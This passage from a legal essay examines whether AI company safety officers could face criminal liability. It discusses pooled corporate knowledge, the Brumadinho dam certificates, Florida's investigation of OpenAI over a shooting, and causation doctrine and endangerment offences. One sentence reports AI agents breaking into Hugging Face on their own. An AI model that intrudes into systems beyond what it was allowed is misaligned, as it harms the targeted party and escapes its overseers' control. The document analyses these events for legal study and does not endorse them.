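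Ignorance also has practical disadvantages. Large AI companies need test results to satisfy regulators and customers, and to find out whether their products work. A record of careful reasoning is also the best evidence that a risk was justified, and a safety officer who kept no records would have to rely on the memories of colleagues who may be trying to avoid conviction themselves. So the incentive to stay ignorant will probably not stop companies from testing, but is more likely to affect smaller choices, like whether to run the follow-up trial, how to word a summary, and when to tell the boss.

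### Knowledge spread over several people

The facts that show a danger may be spread across a company, so that no one person knows them all. One employee may know the trial results, another may know the rule about delay, and a third may have noticed that users keep asking about the dangerous task. The lead may have seen only a summary reporting results within the normal range.

American courts have sometimes allowed prosecutors to prove what a company knew by adding together what its employees knew. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report cash withdrawals over $10,000 and didn't. The trial judge told the jury that if different employees each knew part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court upheld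 the conviction on 31 counts, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge in the course of their work and should not escape liability by doing so.

In 2010, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected this approach in a civil fraud case, because it allows a court to find that a company acted with a guilty mind when nobody in it did. Even the Bank of New England court required the jury to find, in addition to pooled knowledge, that the bank broke the law wilfully, though the jury could infer this from flagrant indifference to the reporting rules.

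None of this works against an individual. In a 1987 case about the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized after leaving port with its bow doors open, the English judge Lord Justice Bingham said: "A case against a personal defendant cannot be fortified by evidence against another defendant." A 2019 case illustrates the rule. The Court of Appeal quashed a restaurant owner's manslaughter conviction over the death of a 15-year-old girl with a nut allergy who had eaten a takeaway meal. The online order had mentioned nuts, but nobody proved that the owner had received this information.

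Where information stays scattered within an AI company, prosecutors may be able to convict only the company, or nobody. A good approval process brings the test results, the threshold and the advice together in front of one person, usually a safety officer. As a result, prosecutors have the clearest individual to charge at the companies with the best processes.

### The engineers who certified the Brumadinho dam

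The fullest public record of what safety professionals knew before a disaster concerns the collapse of a waste dam at a mine owned by Vale near Brumadinho, Brazil, on 25 January 2019. The collapse killed 270 people, though Brazilian reports usually say 272, counting two unborn children. The Brazilian arm of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable in June and September 2018. A dam without such a certificate has to stop operating, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

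Engineers describe a dam's stability with a safety factor, which is its strength divided by the load on it. At 1.0 the dam is about to fail. In Por Dentro de Minas' *Delegado da PF diz que Vale mentiu em simulação na mina* (2024), a federal police chief explains that a dam with a factor of 1.3 can carry its load and 30% more, which leaves room for heavy rain, a tremor or heavy machinery, while 1.09 leaves only 9%. The main fear at Brumadinho was liquefaction, in which solid waste suddenly flows like a liquid.

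The Ministério Público de Minas Gerais, the state prosecutors' office, sets out the calculations and emails in its indictment. In November 2017 a consortium that included TÜV SÜD's Brazilian arm calculated a safety factor of 1.06 for liquefaction, below the minimum of 1.3 recommended by a panel of experts that Vale had convened. In May 2018 TÜV SÜD's engineers did their own analysis and calculated 1.09 for the weakest section they examined.

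On 13 May one of them, Makoto Namba, wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably miss the minimum of 1.3. Namba said that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the certificate, and that without it the whole mine would have to stop at once. Namba expected Vale to pressure them heavily. Another engineer, Arsênio Negro Júnior, feared that Vale would use a different contract as "black mail". A colleague asked whether Vale would keep bringing in new firms until it got the result it wanted. According to the prosecutors, Vale had already pushed aside two firms whose findings or questions threatened the certificate. They also say that TÜV SÜD's consulting contracts with Vale were worth at least five times as much as its auditing contracts.

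On 30 May Namba sent Vale the figures, said he wished they were better, and added that the factor could only improve from there. Two weeks later TÜV SÜD's certificate went to the mining regulator. Prosecutors say that the September report used a minimum of 1.05 instead of 1.3 and cited an American research article to support this. The article compared methods of calculation and proposed no such minimum. One co-author told the *Wall Street Journal* he was perplexed that anyone could read it that way. In the same period TÜV SÜD applied 1.3 to other Vale dams. The certificate also came with conditions, such as no explosions nearby, which the BBC's *Brazil dam* describes as unlikely to be met in a mining area.

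TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. In a statement reported in Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), it says that its Brazilian arm followed the law and technical standards, that the dam was stable when the certificates were issued, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problem. Vale says in its *Clarifications on the Dam I of the Córrego do Feijão Mine* that the dam's safety factor met the world's best practice.

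The defence has a limited argument here, because the Brazilian standard set no fixed minimum for this type of analysis and left the choice to the dam's designer. But the designer had chosen a minimum of 1.3. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) also calls the water-pressure readings behind the calculation unreliable. That makes it harder to say that the engineers knew the dam was unsafe, but it also gave them less reason to certify it as safe.

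Prosecutors charged 16 people, five of them from TÜV SÜD, with aggravated homicide. The charge depends on *dolo eventual*, a form of intention in Brazilian law that covers someone who sees that people may die and accepts it. Someone who sees the danger but sincerely trusts that it won't happen is guilty only of negligent homicide. The emails support both readings. An engineer wrote that he couldn't properly sign, and his firm then signed, which suggests that he knew the risk was unjustified. But Namba's remark that the factor could only improve suggests that he believed the dam would hold.

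The change of minimum may be the part of the case most relevant to AI, because AI companies also set many of their own safety thresholds. A safety officer who lowered a threshold after seeing a bad result, to let a model through, would leave similar evidence. A change made before the test, with reasons, would be far easier to defend.

The emails also support the concern about what people tell their bosses. One colleague wanted to involve the manager in Germany only once the results were final, because preliminary results might cause needless alarm.

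The Brumadinho dam case is not close to a verdict. Hearings began on 23 February 2026, with 76 sessions planned up to May 2027, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026). On 16 June, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice unanimously refused to stop the case against engineers from both companies, as Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho* reports. Defence lawyers had argued that a later police report blamed the collapse on drilling into the dam, a cause the indictment did not mention. The judges left that dispute for the trial. The trial court has 166 witnesses to hear and expects to start questioning the defendants in March 2027, more than eight years after the collapse.

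A Munich court started hearing TÜV SÜD engineers on 2 December 2026 in a civil claim for more than €600 million. Último Segundo also reports that a separate criminal case in Germany is moving so slowly that it may run out of time. Brazilian courts do sometimes imprison people over dam collapses, even if years later. In September 2026, a court sentenced managers of the mining company Samarco to prison over the 2015 collapse at Mariana (Chiodi, 2026, *Justiça condena gerentes da Samarco à prisão*).

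### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner of the shooting, and he has pleaded not guilty. Chat records tied to Ikner include questions about when the student union was busiest and how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*.

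A year later, on 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. He said that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on weapons, ammunition, timing and location, and that a person who had done the same would face charges as "a principal in first-degree murder". He plans to look at "who knew what, designed what or should have known what" (Gold, 2026, *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*). The state has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and its policies on reporting possible crimes.

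Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, who faces the same punishment as the person who carried it out. But the state's standard jury instructions require that the person consciously intended the crime to be committed and did or said something meant to help or encourage it. ChatGPT is not a person and can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would need to show that a human had that intent. Nobody has suggested that an OpenAI employee wanted a shooting at the university.

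The detail of ChatGPT's answers does little to show that any employee wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security treats detailed, tailored help as a sign of that intent, and ChatGPT's replies were certainly more tailored than FedEx's deliveries. Tailored help supports the inference because a person usually chooses to give it, but no employee wrote these replies. Employees decided how to train the model and what it should refuse, and those decisions applied to millions of users.

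Uthmeier's phrase "should have known" points to a different charge, manslaughter by culpable negligence. In Florida, culpable negligence means reckless disregard for human life, and it covers a defendant who knew, or reasonably should have known, that the conduct was likely to cause death or serious injury. A prosecutor would not need to prove intent to kill, but would still have to find one person at OpenAI with enough information to see how likely death or serious injury was.

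OpenAI says ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime. Its spokesperson told Gold that the chatbot gave factual answers available in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. OpenAI also says it identified the account after learning of the shooting and passed the information to the police. If that is right, and no employee had seen the chats beforehand, the case is weaker than the one over Tumbler Ridge, where staff had reviewed the shooter's conversations months earlier. The employees would have known only that some users might ask such questions, unless internal documents show something more specific, such as a test in which the model helped to plan a shooting.

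So far Florida has taken OpenAI to court only in a civil case. Attorney General Uthmeier sued on 1 June 2026, after widening the investigation to cover possible criminal charges (WFSU News, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). On 28 September he asked the judge to temporarily halt development of new OpenAI models until the company adds safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). He also wants a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid crimes (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). That may be a sign that the existing law is hard to use against them.

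## Causation when many people and events contribute to the harm

If Florida's prosecutors found one person at OpenAI who knew enough, they would still have to prove that this person's decision caused the two deaths at the university. A homicide charge fails without that proof, however bad the decision was. Causation is hard to prove in AI cases because dozens of people decide how a company builds, tests and releases a system, and the killer often makes the last decision before a death.

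### Two tests for a cause

Courts start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act or omission (the but-for test). In the English case *R v White* (1910), a son put cyanide in his mother's drink, but she died of a heart attack before the poison could work. Because she would have died anyway, he was guilty of attempted murder rather than murder.

The defendant's contribution does not have to be the main cause of the harm. At the trial that led to *Benjamin Luke Field v R*, a 2026 murder appeal, the judge told the jury that an act causes a death if it is "more than a minimal cause" of it. So a safety officer gains little by pointing out that others also contributed to the harm.

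American courts can be stricter about contributions. In *Burrage v United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin along with several other drugs, and experts could say only that the heroin had contributed. Federal law imposed a minimum of 20 years in prison on a dealer if death "results from" the drug. The US Supreme Court held that this was not enough and that prosecutors had to show the man would have lived without the heroin. Prosecutors would face the same difficulty if someone died after months of illness, debt and conversations with a chatbot.

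The second test, legal cause, exists because the first covers far too many people. A murderer's grandparents, for example, are a but-for cause of the murder. On 23 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada told courts in negligence suits to say "remoteness" instead of "legal causation". Canadian Litigation Counsel's *Hemmings v. Padmore, 2026 SCC 34* (2026) explains that judges should first apply the but-for test and then ask whether the injury is too remote from the wrongdoing, which depends on whether it was reasonably foreseeable. Plaxton (2026), in *The dustbin of history?*, quotes three of the judges, who see the second question as more about law and policy than fact. The ruling covers only civil suits, but the point also holds for crimes, where a court that finds a safety officer too remote from a death is mostly deciding whether it would be fair to blame them.

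### When someone else makes the last choice

In 1996 Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) because Bosque had chosen to inject himself. The Lords held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when the user is "a fully informed and responsible adult" who takes the drug freely. According to *Benjamin Field and The King* (2026), the Court of Appeal's summary of its ruling in that case, another person's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is free, deliberate and informed.

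Field was a harder case for that rule. Benjamin Field, a churchwarden, faked a loving relationship with Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old lecturer who changed his will in Field's favour. Farquhar died in 2015 after drinking whisky and taking a sedative. A jury convicted Field of murder in 2019. The judge had told them that Farquhar's decision to drink was not informed if he did not know Field wanted the drink to kill him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in April 2026 and ordered a retrial.

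The list of issues in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Field* (2026) shows that the prosecution's appeal gave the justices a chance to reconsider *Kennedy*. The prosecution lost on 2 December, so *Kennedy* seems safe for now. LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial* reports Lord Leggatt's reasoning that whisky has the same effect on the drinker whatever the person pouring it intends.

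Because the killer in the invented example knew what they were doing, the safety lead probably did not legally cause the three deaths under *Kennedy*, even if the killer could not have carried out the killings without the model. This may be the biggest obstacle in England to a manslaughter charge over the misuse of AI.

The obstacle is smaller when the person who makes the last choice has been misled. Bosque knew that the syringe held heroin, but a patient who takes a dangerous dose because a medical chatbot recommended it has not made an informed choice. A safety officer who knew that the chatbot got doses wrong could therefore hardly rely on *Kennedy*. Field's barrister accepted that someone who coaxes a weak swimmer into the water with a false promise of rescue could be liable if the swimmer drowns. A company that promised users in crisis that a human would step in, knowing that nobody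 would, seems to be in much the same position.

*Kennedy* also protects a supplier only when the other person is a responsible adult. This limit matters in cases like that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI.

It is also not always clear when a person's free choice breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a man, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. He chose euthanasia in Belgium, where it was legal. The trial judge held that his request and the doctors' injection broke the chain. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2018 and sent the case to a jury, which acquitted her of murder but convicted her over the acid attack. Several academics think the appeal judges departed from *Kennedy*.

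Parliament can also choose a looser test of causation for a particular offence. In a 1998 pollution case, someone opened the unlocked tap on a company's diesel tank and the fuel ran into a river. The House of Lords held that the company had caused the pollution, because vandalism is an ordinary risk that a tank owner should expect. The Lords later refused to apply that reasoning to manslaughter, but a legislature could adopt it for AI offences.

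American courts put more weight on whether the final actor's choice was foreseeable. In 2021, 15-year-old Ethan Crumbley shot and killed four students at his Michigan high school with a gun his parents had bought him. The school had called them in that morning over a violent drawing, but they left him there. They argued that the killings were their son's own act. Michigan's Court of Appeals held in 2023 that his act would not break the chain of causation if it was reasonably foreseeable, and in 2024 two juries convicted the parents of involuntary manslaughter. The parents were worried about one particular boy, whereas a safety lead usually knows only that somebody among millions of users may be dangerous. The staff who read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages were closer to the parents' position, but they had not supplied a gun.

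*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes holding AI companies liable for misuse by outsiders. The proposal is modeled on the nuclear industry, where operators remain liable for harm that third parties do if the operators' security was inadequate. That is a sensible way to decide who pays, but it is less useful to a prosecutor. Nuclear liability is mostly about compensation from a company, and a court can order compensation without finding that anyone deserves prison.

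None of this helps a defendant if the AI system did the harm by itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no outsider made a free and informed decision to attack. The law does not treat software as a person, so an agent's actions would probably not break the chain of causation. A safety officer who approves an autonomous agent for internal use may therefore find it harder to dispute causation than one who releases a chatbot that a murderer later consults.

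### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge officials by their own contributions and excuses, and did not think that one person is less to blame because others are also to blame. He rejected holding whoever is at the top responsible for everything, because that ignores what that person could control. He also rejected holding the whole group responsible, because that lets individuals avoid personal responsibility.

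With AI, many of the people who contribute to a harm work for other organisations. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes how Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes to separate their contributions. He divides the human choices behind a harmful output into five layers: what the developers told the system to optimise, how they trained it, how someone deployed it, what the user asked for, and how the company monitored it afterwards. At each layer he asks whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility.

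The safety lead in the invented example belongs in the deployment layer, and also in the monitoring layer if misuse reports came in later. Hilbert's scheme would give investigators a good list of people to interview. But Hilbert admits that the evidence often can't show how much each company contributed, and turns to civil law. Under American hazardous waste law, one polluter may have to pay for an entire clean-up when nobody can divide the harm. Hilbert also suggests presuming that a company was careless if foreseeable harm occurs, unless the company can show otherwise. Neither idea transfers well to criminal trials, where the prosecution must prove its case against each defendant and the defendant has to prove very little.

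### The leather spray directors

If a committee of five directors votes unanimously to keep selling a dangerous product, each can say that their vote made no difference, because the other four would have outvoted them. A court that applied the but-for test to each director in turn would acquit all five.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) addressed that argument in its *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990). According to the judgment, a maker of shoe-care products began receiving reports in late autumn 1980 that people had fallen ill after using its leather sprays. They had coughs, fever and trouble breathing, and doctors regularly found fluid in their lungs. Some went into intensive care, though most soon recovered.

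The company looked for the cause and didn't find it. It reversed a recent increase in silicone oil, then removed the oil altogether, then went back to an earlier supplier of resins, but the reports kept coming. In April 1981 it stopped making and selling some sprays, then restarted a few days later when its own laboratory found nothing.

On 12 May 1981 the managing directors held a special meeting. The head of the central laboratory told them that nothing so far showed the sprays were toxic and that there was no reason for a recall. He suggested outside tests and better warnings on the cans. The directors agreed, and decided to consider a recall only if the tests revealed a "genuine product defect" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The heads of two sales subsidiaries adopted the same policy. More people fell ill, and the company began a recall in September 1983 only after the federal health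 authorities intervened.

The regional court in Mainz convicted four directors of causing bodily harm. The longest prison sentence was 18 months, and the court suspended all the prison terms. The BGH upheld the convictions, although nobody had identified the harmful substance. The judges held that prosecutors need not explain how a product causes harm if the evidence rules out every other cause. The illnesses had followed a very similar course, and animals exposed to the sprays had suffered comparable lung damage.

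The BGH held that directors who unanimously decide against a necessary recall are joint perpetrators, so the law attributes the decision to each of them. It also held that each director had to do everything possible and reasonable to bring about a recall, and that one who didn't try was liable even if the others would have refused.

A German court would probably treat a safety committee that unanimously approved a dangerous model in much the same way, provided that its members had the power to decide. The trial court had fined the chief chemist, who had only an advisory role, for aiding the directors by informing them inadequately, but the BGH acquitted him.

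The ruling may also help prosecutors in AI cases. Even a model's makers can't fully explain its outputs, but a court could find that an output led to a death without knowing why the model produced it. However, none of the victims had misused the sprays, and the BGH noted that misuse could have relieved the directors of responsibility, though it would not have broken the causal link. A murderer who plans a killing with a chatbot is plainly misusing it, so a safety officer could still argue that the misuse relieves them of responsibility.

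### The chance that the model made the difference

Even if a court accepts that the killer's choice does not break the chain of causation, the safety lead has a defence, because the killer might have succeeded without the model, as the five novices did.

Epidemiologists face the same question when a smoker gets lung cancer, since some non-smokers get it too. They start from the relative risk, RR, which is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. The chance that the exposure caused a particular case is then

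(RR − 1) / RR

In the trial, 30% of novices succeeded with the model and 12.5% without it, so RR is 0.30/0.125 = 2.4, and the formula gives 1.4/2.4, or 58%. Of the twelve novices who succeeded with the model, about five would have succeeded anyway, and the other seven needed it.

A civil court needs only a probability of causation above 50%, which corresponds to a relative risk (RR) above 2, and some American courts have required an RR that high from people suing over drugs and chemicals. Proof beyond reasonable doubt has no official percentage, but 58% is far too low. If a court required 95%, the RR would have to be 20.

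Even if all forty novices with the model had succeeded in the invented trial, RR would have been only 1/0.125 = 8, which gives 87.5%. A ratio of 20 is possible only if no more than one novice in twenty succeeds unaided. So the statistics help prosecutors most on tasks that almost nobody can do unaided, which are also the tasks for which a safety officer has the most reason to refuse approval.

The 58% also rests on several assumptions.

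- The ratio has to be right. With forty people in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval for RR runs from about 0.9 to 6.2. At the bottom of that range the model did not help at all, and at the top the probability is 84%.
- The killer has to resemble the novices. A killer with a chemistry degree needed the model less.
- The killer must have used much the same model. Companies change models and safeguards after release, and users find ways around them.
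- The model must not have hindered anyone who would have succeeded alone. If it did, it must have helped more people than the totals suggest, and 58% is too low.
- The killer must have been going to try anyway. The novices attempted the task because someone asked them to. If the model gave the killer the idea, 58% is again too low.

Evidence about the killer can matter more than any of this. If the chat log shows that the killer was stuck for six weeks, asked the model, and solved the problem that afternoon, a jury can disregard the evidence about the forty novices. The same is true if the killer's notebook contains the full method, dated before the first chat.

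Without such evidence, even a very high probability of causation should make a court uneasy. If twenty killers had all used a model with a relative risk of 20, a court that found causation in every case would expect to be wrong once, and would not know which case it had got wrong.

### When the complaint is that someone did nothing

Prosecutors would have to prove more against the regulator's case officer, who only filed the results. They would have to show that the company would have obeyed a request for delay, that the delay would have lasted until after the attack or led to a fix, and that the killer could not have turned to another company's model.

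Suppose there was a 60% chance that the company would have obeyed and a 50% chance that no other model would have served instead. Assume too that any delay would have been long enough. Then the chance that a request would have prevented the deaths is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.58 = 0.17

That is about one in six. With both invented figures raised to 90%, the result is still only 47%, which would lose even a civil case. (Multiplying like this is valid only if each figure already assumes that the steps before it happened.)

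This calculation helps the safety lead less, because the lead's refusal would very likely have stopped the release unless the chief executive overruled it. The argument that another model would have served the same purpose is also weaker for someone who signed a release than for someone who did nothing. A poisoner can't plead that somebody else was about to shoot the victim, and German courts generally ignore such substitute causes when the defendant acted. It is an open question whether a rival's chatbot counts as a substitute cause.

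Courts have convicted people for omissions even when the estimated chance that acting would have prevented the harm was below 95%. In a 1989 case in Japan, a man injected a 13-year-old girl with a stimulant and left her in a hotel room when she fell seriously ill. Experts thought prompt treatment would have saved her eight or nine times out of ten, and the Supreme Court accepted that as proof of causation beyond reasonable doubt. Italy's highest court ruled in 2002 that judges should not infer causation from a percentage, whether high or low, and must use the evidence in the particular case to rule out other explanations.

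### The L'Aquila earthquake

The most famous test of the Italian approach followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila. The city had months of small tremors early that year, and on 31 March a government commission on major risks met there. Around the time of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, said in a television interview that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, which is not what seismologists believe. He also agreed with the interviewer that people could have a glass of wine. On 6 April a large earthquake killed 309 people.

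Italy charged De Bernardinis and six experts with assessing the earthquake risk carelessly and reassuring the public, although newspapers around the world reported that they were being prosecuted for failing to predict the earthquake. Many families in L'Aquila usually left the house after a strong tremor and slept in the car or in a square. Two noticeable shocks came in the hours before the main earthquake. According to the prosecution, some people stayed in bed that night because officials had told them not to worry.

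Prosecutors therefore had to prove why particular people, now dead, had stayed indoors. They relied on relatives and friends, who described what each victim used to do after tremors and what changed after the commission's visit. An anthropologist also testified that reassurance from scientists can displace a traditional habit. The case covered only about thirty of the 309 deaths. In October 2012 the judge convicted all seven defendants of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for.

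In November 2014 the appeal court acquitted the six experts. It held that the reassurance had come from De Bernardinis's interview, for which they were not responsible, and that their scientific discussion had to be judged by scientific standards. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction only for deaths where the evidence connected the victim's decision to what he had said, and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed the result in November 2015.

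I find the appeal court's approach persuasive on causation.

Victims could only have relied on reassurance that had reached them, and the experts' remarks at the meeting mostly had not. If an official announced on television that an AI system was safe, prosecutors would likewise need a victim who heard the announcement and used the system because of it. The three victims in the invented example had probably never heard of the model.

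### Which AI harms leave a trail

L'Aquila's prosecutors had to rely on what relatives remembered. Chatbots often leave a timestamped log of every word the user read, so some AI harms are unusually easy to trace. For example, a person might ask a chatbot about a medicine, take the dose it recommends, and die that night. Or an AI agent might break into a company's server and leave records that match the company's own.

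Even a complete log does not show what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI's defence over the Florida shooting is partly that ChatGPT gave answers available in public sources, which implies that the shooter could have found them anyway. Users may also consult several chatbots and get the same answer from each. The leather spray ruling would not help in that case, because it holds people responsible for a decision they made together, and rival companies decide separately.

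Other harms appear only in statistics. Fraud, depression and suicide are common without AI, so a case in which a chatbot played a part may look like any other. The leather spray victims, by contrast, had a sudden and unusual illness right after using the product. People rarely get fluid in the lungs after polishing shoes, so RR in the formula was very high.

In a German case about wood preservatives, people who had treated their homes with them complained of a wide range of symptoms, and scientists disagreed about whether the chemicals were to blame. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 1995) held that a trial court may still find causation if the evidence as a whole convinces it, but overturned the convictions of two managers because of a problem with an expert witness.

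AI could fall far outside even that approach. Suppose a chatbot raised the suicide rate among its users by 5%, so that RR is 1.05. The formula gives 0.05/1.05, or just under 5%. Among 1,000 users who died by suicide, about 48 would have lived without the chatbot, which is more than die in many disasters that lead to criminal trials. But for any one of the 1,000, the odds would be about twenty to one that the chatbot made no difference. Unless prosecutors could identify some of the 48 from the logs, they could not name a single victim in a manslaughter charge, and would need an offence that does not require proof of harm.

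## Offences that punish the risk and not the harm

Driving over the alcohol limit is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. Lawyers call this an endangerment offence, a crime of creating a serious risk, whether or not harm follows.

An offence like this removes most of the arguments about causation. Prosecutors could charge the safety lead in the invented example the day after the release, before anyone had died. They wouldn't have to prove that the killer needed the model, and the defence couldn't argue that the killer's free choice broke the chain of causation, because the crime doesn't require one. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the risk was serious and that the lead had the required state of mind. If the charge were based on an omission, they would also have to show that the lead had a legal duty to act.

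How big the risk was is a separate question from whether the model caused a particular death. Suppose that twenty users a year seriously attempt the dangerous task and the safeguards stop eighteen of them. Each of the other two has a 30% chance of success with the model, against 12.5% without it, a difference of 17.5 percentage points. If the model never hinders anyone, the chance that it makes the difference for at least one of them is

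1 − (1 − 0.175)² = 0.32

or about one in three each year. A lead who saw only a one-in-three chance that the trial result was real would put the risk at about one in ten. Most juries would probably call that serious when the task can kill people. But the figure rests on guesses about users and safeguards, and the defence would find an expert with lower guesses.

Endangerment offences are also arguably fairer. If two safety leads sign identical approvals on identical evidence, and a user of one of the models later kills someone, only the lead who approved that model could face a manslaughter charge, even though only luck separates them. An endangerment offence treats both leads alike, though it usually carries a much lighter sentence than homicide.

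### Reckless endangerment in the United States

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, and many states have copied parts of it. Section 211.2 makes it a misdemeanour to act recklessly in a way that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Recklessness requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The maximum sentence is a year.

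For the safety lead, the argument about state of mind would be much the same as in a manslaughter case. Proving danger would be harder. Prosecutors usually bring this charge when the danger is close and physical, as when someone shoots into an occupied house. The safety lead's release endangers people only if a stranger decides to attack them. The killer's choice no longer matters for causation, but the defence could still use it to argue that the release did not put anyone in danger. The words "may place" help the prosecution, though no court seems to have read them that broadly.

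The need to prove recklessness can also defeat a charge when the danger is obvious. In 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after taking a curve at more than twice the speed limit, and eight people died. Prosecutors charged the engineer, Brandon Bostian, with manslaughter, causing a catastrophe and endangering the passengers. The defence said he had lost track of where the train was, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him on all counts.

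The catastrophe charge comes from another part of the Code, section 220.2, and Pennsylvania has adopted its own version. The charge covers fires, floods, poison gas and other means of causing "potentially widespread injury or damage". The section also punishes anyone who knowingly or recklessly fails to take reasonable steps against a catastrophe, if they know they have an official, contractual or other legal duty to do so or if they assented to the act that threatens it. Signing off on a deployment fits the word "assented" fairly well. The section might cover a model that helped people make a weapon of mass destruction, but it probably would not cover three deaths.

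The case officer has little to fear from either section, because the officer probably had no legal duty to act.

State laws on reckless endangerment vary. New York treats it as a felony, with up to seven years in prison, only where the defendant showed "depraved indifference to human life". California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has no general offence of reckless endangerment, only narrower ones such as child endangerment and reckless driving.

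### Knowing endangerment under the Clean Air Act

Congress added a much heavier offence to the Clean Air Act in 1990. It applies to anyone who knowingly releases a listed hazardous pollutant into the air and knows at the time that this puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An individual can get up to 15 years in prison.

Under the Act, an individual is criminally responsible only for what they actually knew or believed, not for what a colleague knew, although prosecutors may use evidence of wilful blindness. Employees who carry out their normal work on the employer's orders are mostly exempt, unless the violation was knowing and wilful. Negligent releases are a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of one year in prison.

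The Act doesn't apply to AI, because a model is not an air pollutant. A legislature that wanted a serious crime for AI could copy it, but the safety lead would probably be innocent under such a law. Nobody can know from one ambiguous trial that a particular person, or even a particular town, is in imminent danger. The case officer, who knew less and released nothing, would be even less likely to be guilty.

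Much depends on the word "imminent". A lead who saw in the chat logs that a user was assembling a weapon, and kept the user's access open, might meet the test, but one who knew that somebody would probably misuse the model within the year might not.

Prosecutors have found the offence hard to prove even with real pollutants. They used it against the mining company W. R. Grace and several of its executives over asbestos from a mine in Libby, Montana, where hundreds of people had fallen ill. In 2009 a jury acquitted the company and the three executives still on trial. The judge had criticised the prosecution for holding back evidence about an important witness, so the prosecutors' conduct may explain the verdict as much as the statute does.

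### Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act

In Britain, section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employee to take reasonable care at work for the safety of anyone their acts or omissions may affect. Breaking this duty is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Ordinary carelessness is enough for a conviction, which makes the offence easier to prosecute than those that require proof of recklessness or gross negligence.

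These offences do not require an injury. When inspectors found the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease in the cooling towers of the Science Museum in London, the museum argued that nobody had shown the public had inhaled it. The Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction in 1993 because the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is concerned with the possibility of danger. The House of Lords later added that the risk must be real, not trivial or fanciful.

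The Act applies well beyond factories. In 2005 police in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. Prosecutors did not think they had enough evidence to charge any officer over the killing, but they charged the police force under the Act with exposing the public to risk. A jury convicted the force in 2007 and added that the commander of the operation bore no personal blame.

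If the invented company were British, section 7 would probably be the most serious threat to the safety lead. A jury would ask only whether a reasonably careful person in the job would have signed, and the lead's breaking a company rule without recording a reason is strong evidence that such a person would not have. The lead would argue that Parliament never meant a workplace statute to cover what a stranger does with a chatbot. No court seems to have decided that question.

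Section 7 also covers the case officer, who escapes liability under other offences, because its duty extends to omissions and applies to every employee. Prosecutors can't charge a government department under the Act, but they can charge the civil servants who work there. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Rose* would not help an officer who filed the results unopened, since taking reasonable care can include reading them. Even so, a court would probably hesitate to read section 7 this way, because any careless official paperwork that touched on safety would then be a crime, and Britain has a separate, more serious offence for officials who neglect their duty.

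Under section 37, a director, manager or similar officer is also guilty of a company's offence under the Act if they consented to it, connived at it or made it possible by neglect. Neglect can include failing to ask questions when the circumstances called for them. "Manager" covers only people with real power over company policy. The Court of Appeal held this in *R v Boal* (1992), a case on the same wording in a fire safety law, when it quashed the convictions of an assistant manager at a London bookshop. A chief executive who approves a release fits this definition, but an adviser without a veto doesn't. A safety lead with the power to sign off a release fits only if they also had a say in how the company was run.

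### Italy's offence for unsafe AI

Italy now has an endangerment offence written for AI. Law 132 of 2025, its general AI law, instructed the government to make it a crime to fail to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI systems, if the failure creates a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. The government also had to consider how much control the accused actually had over the system.

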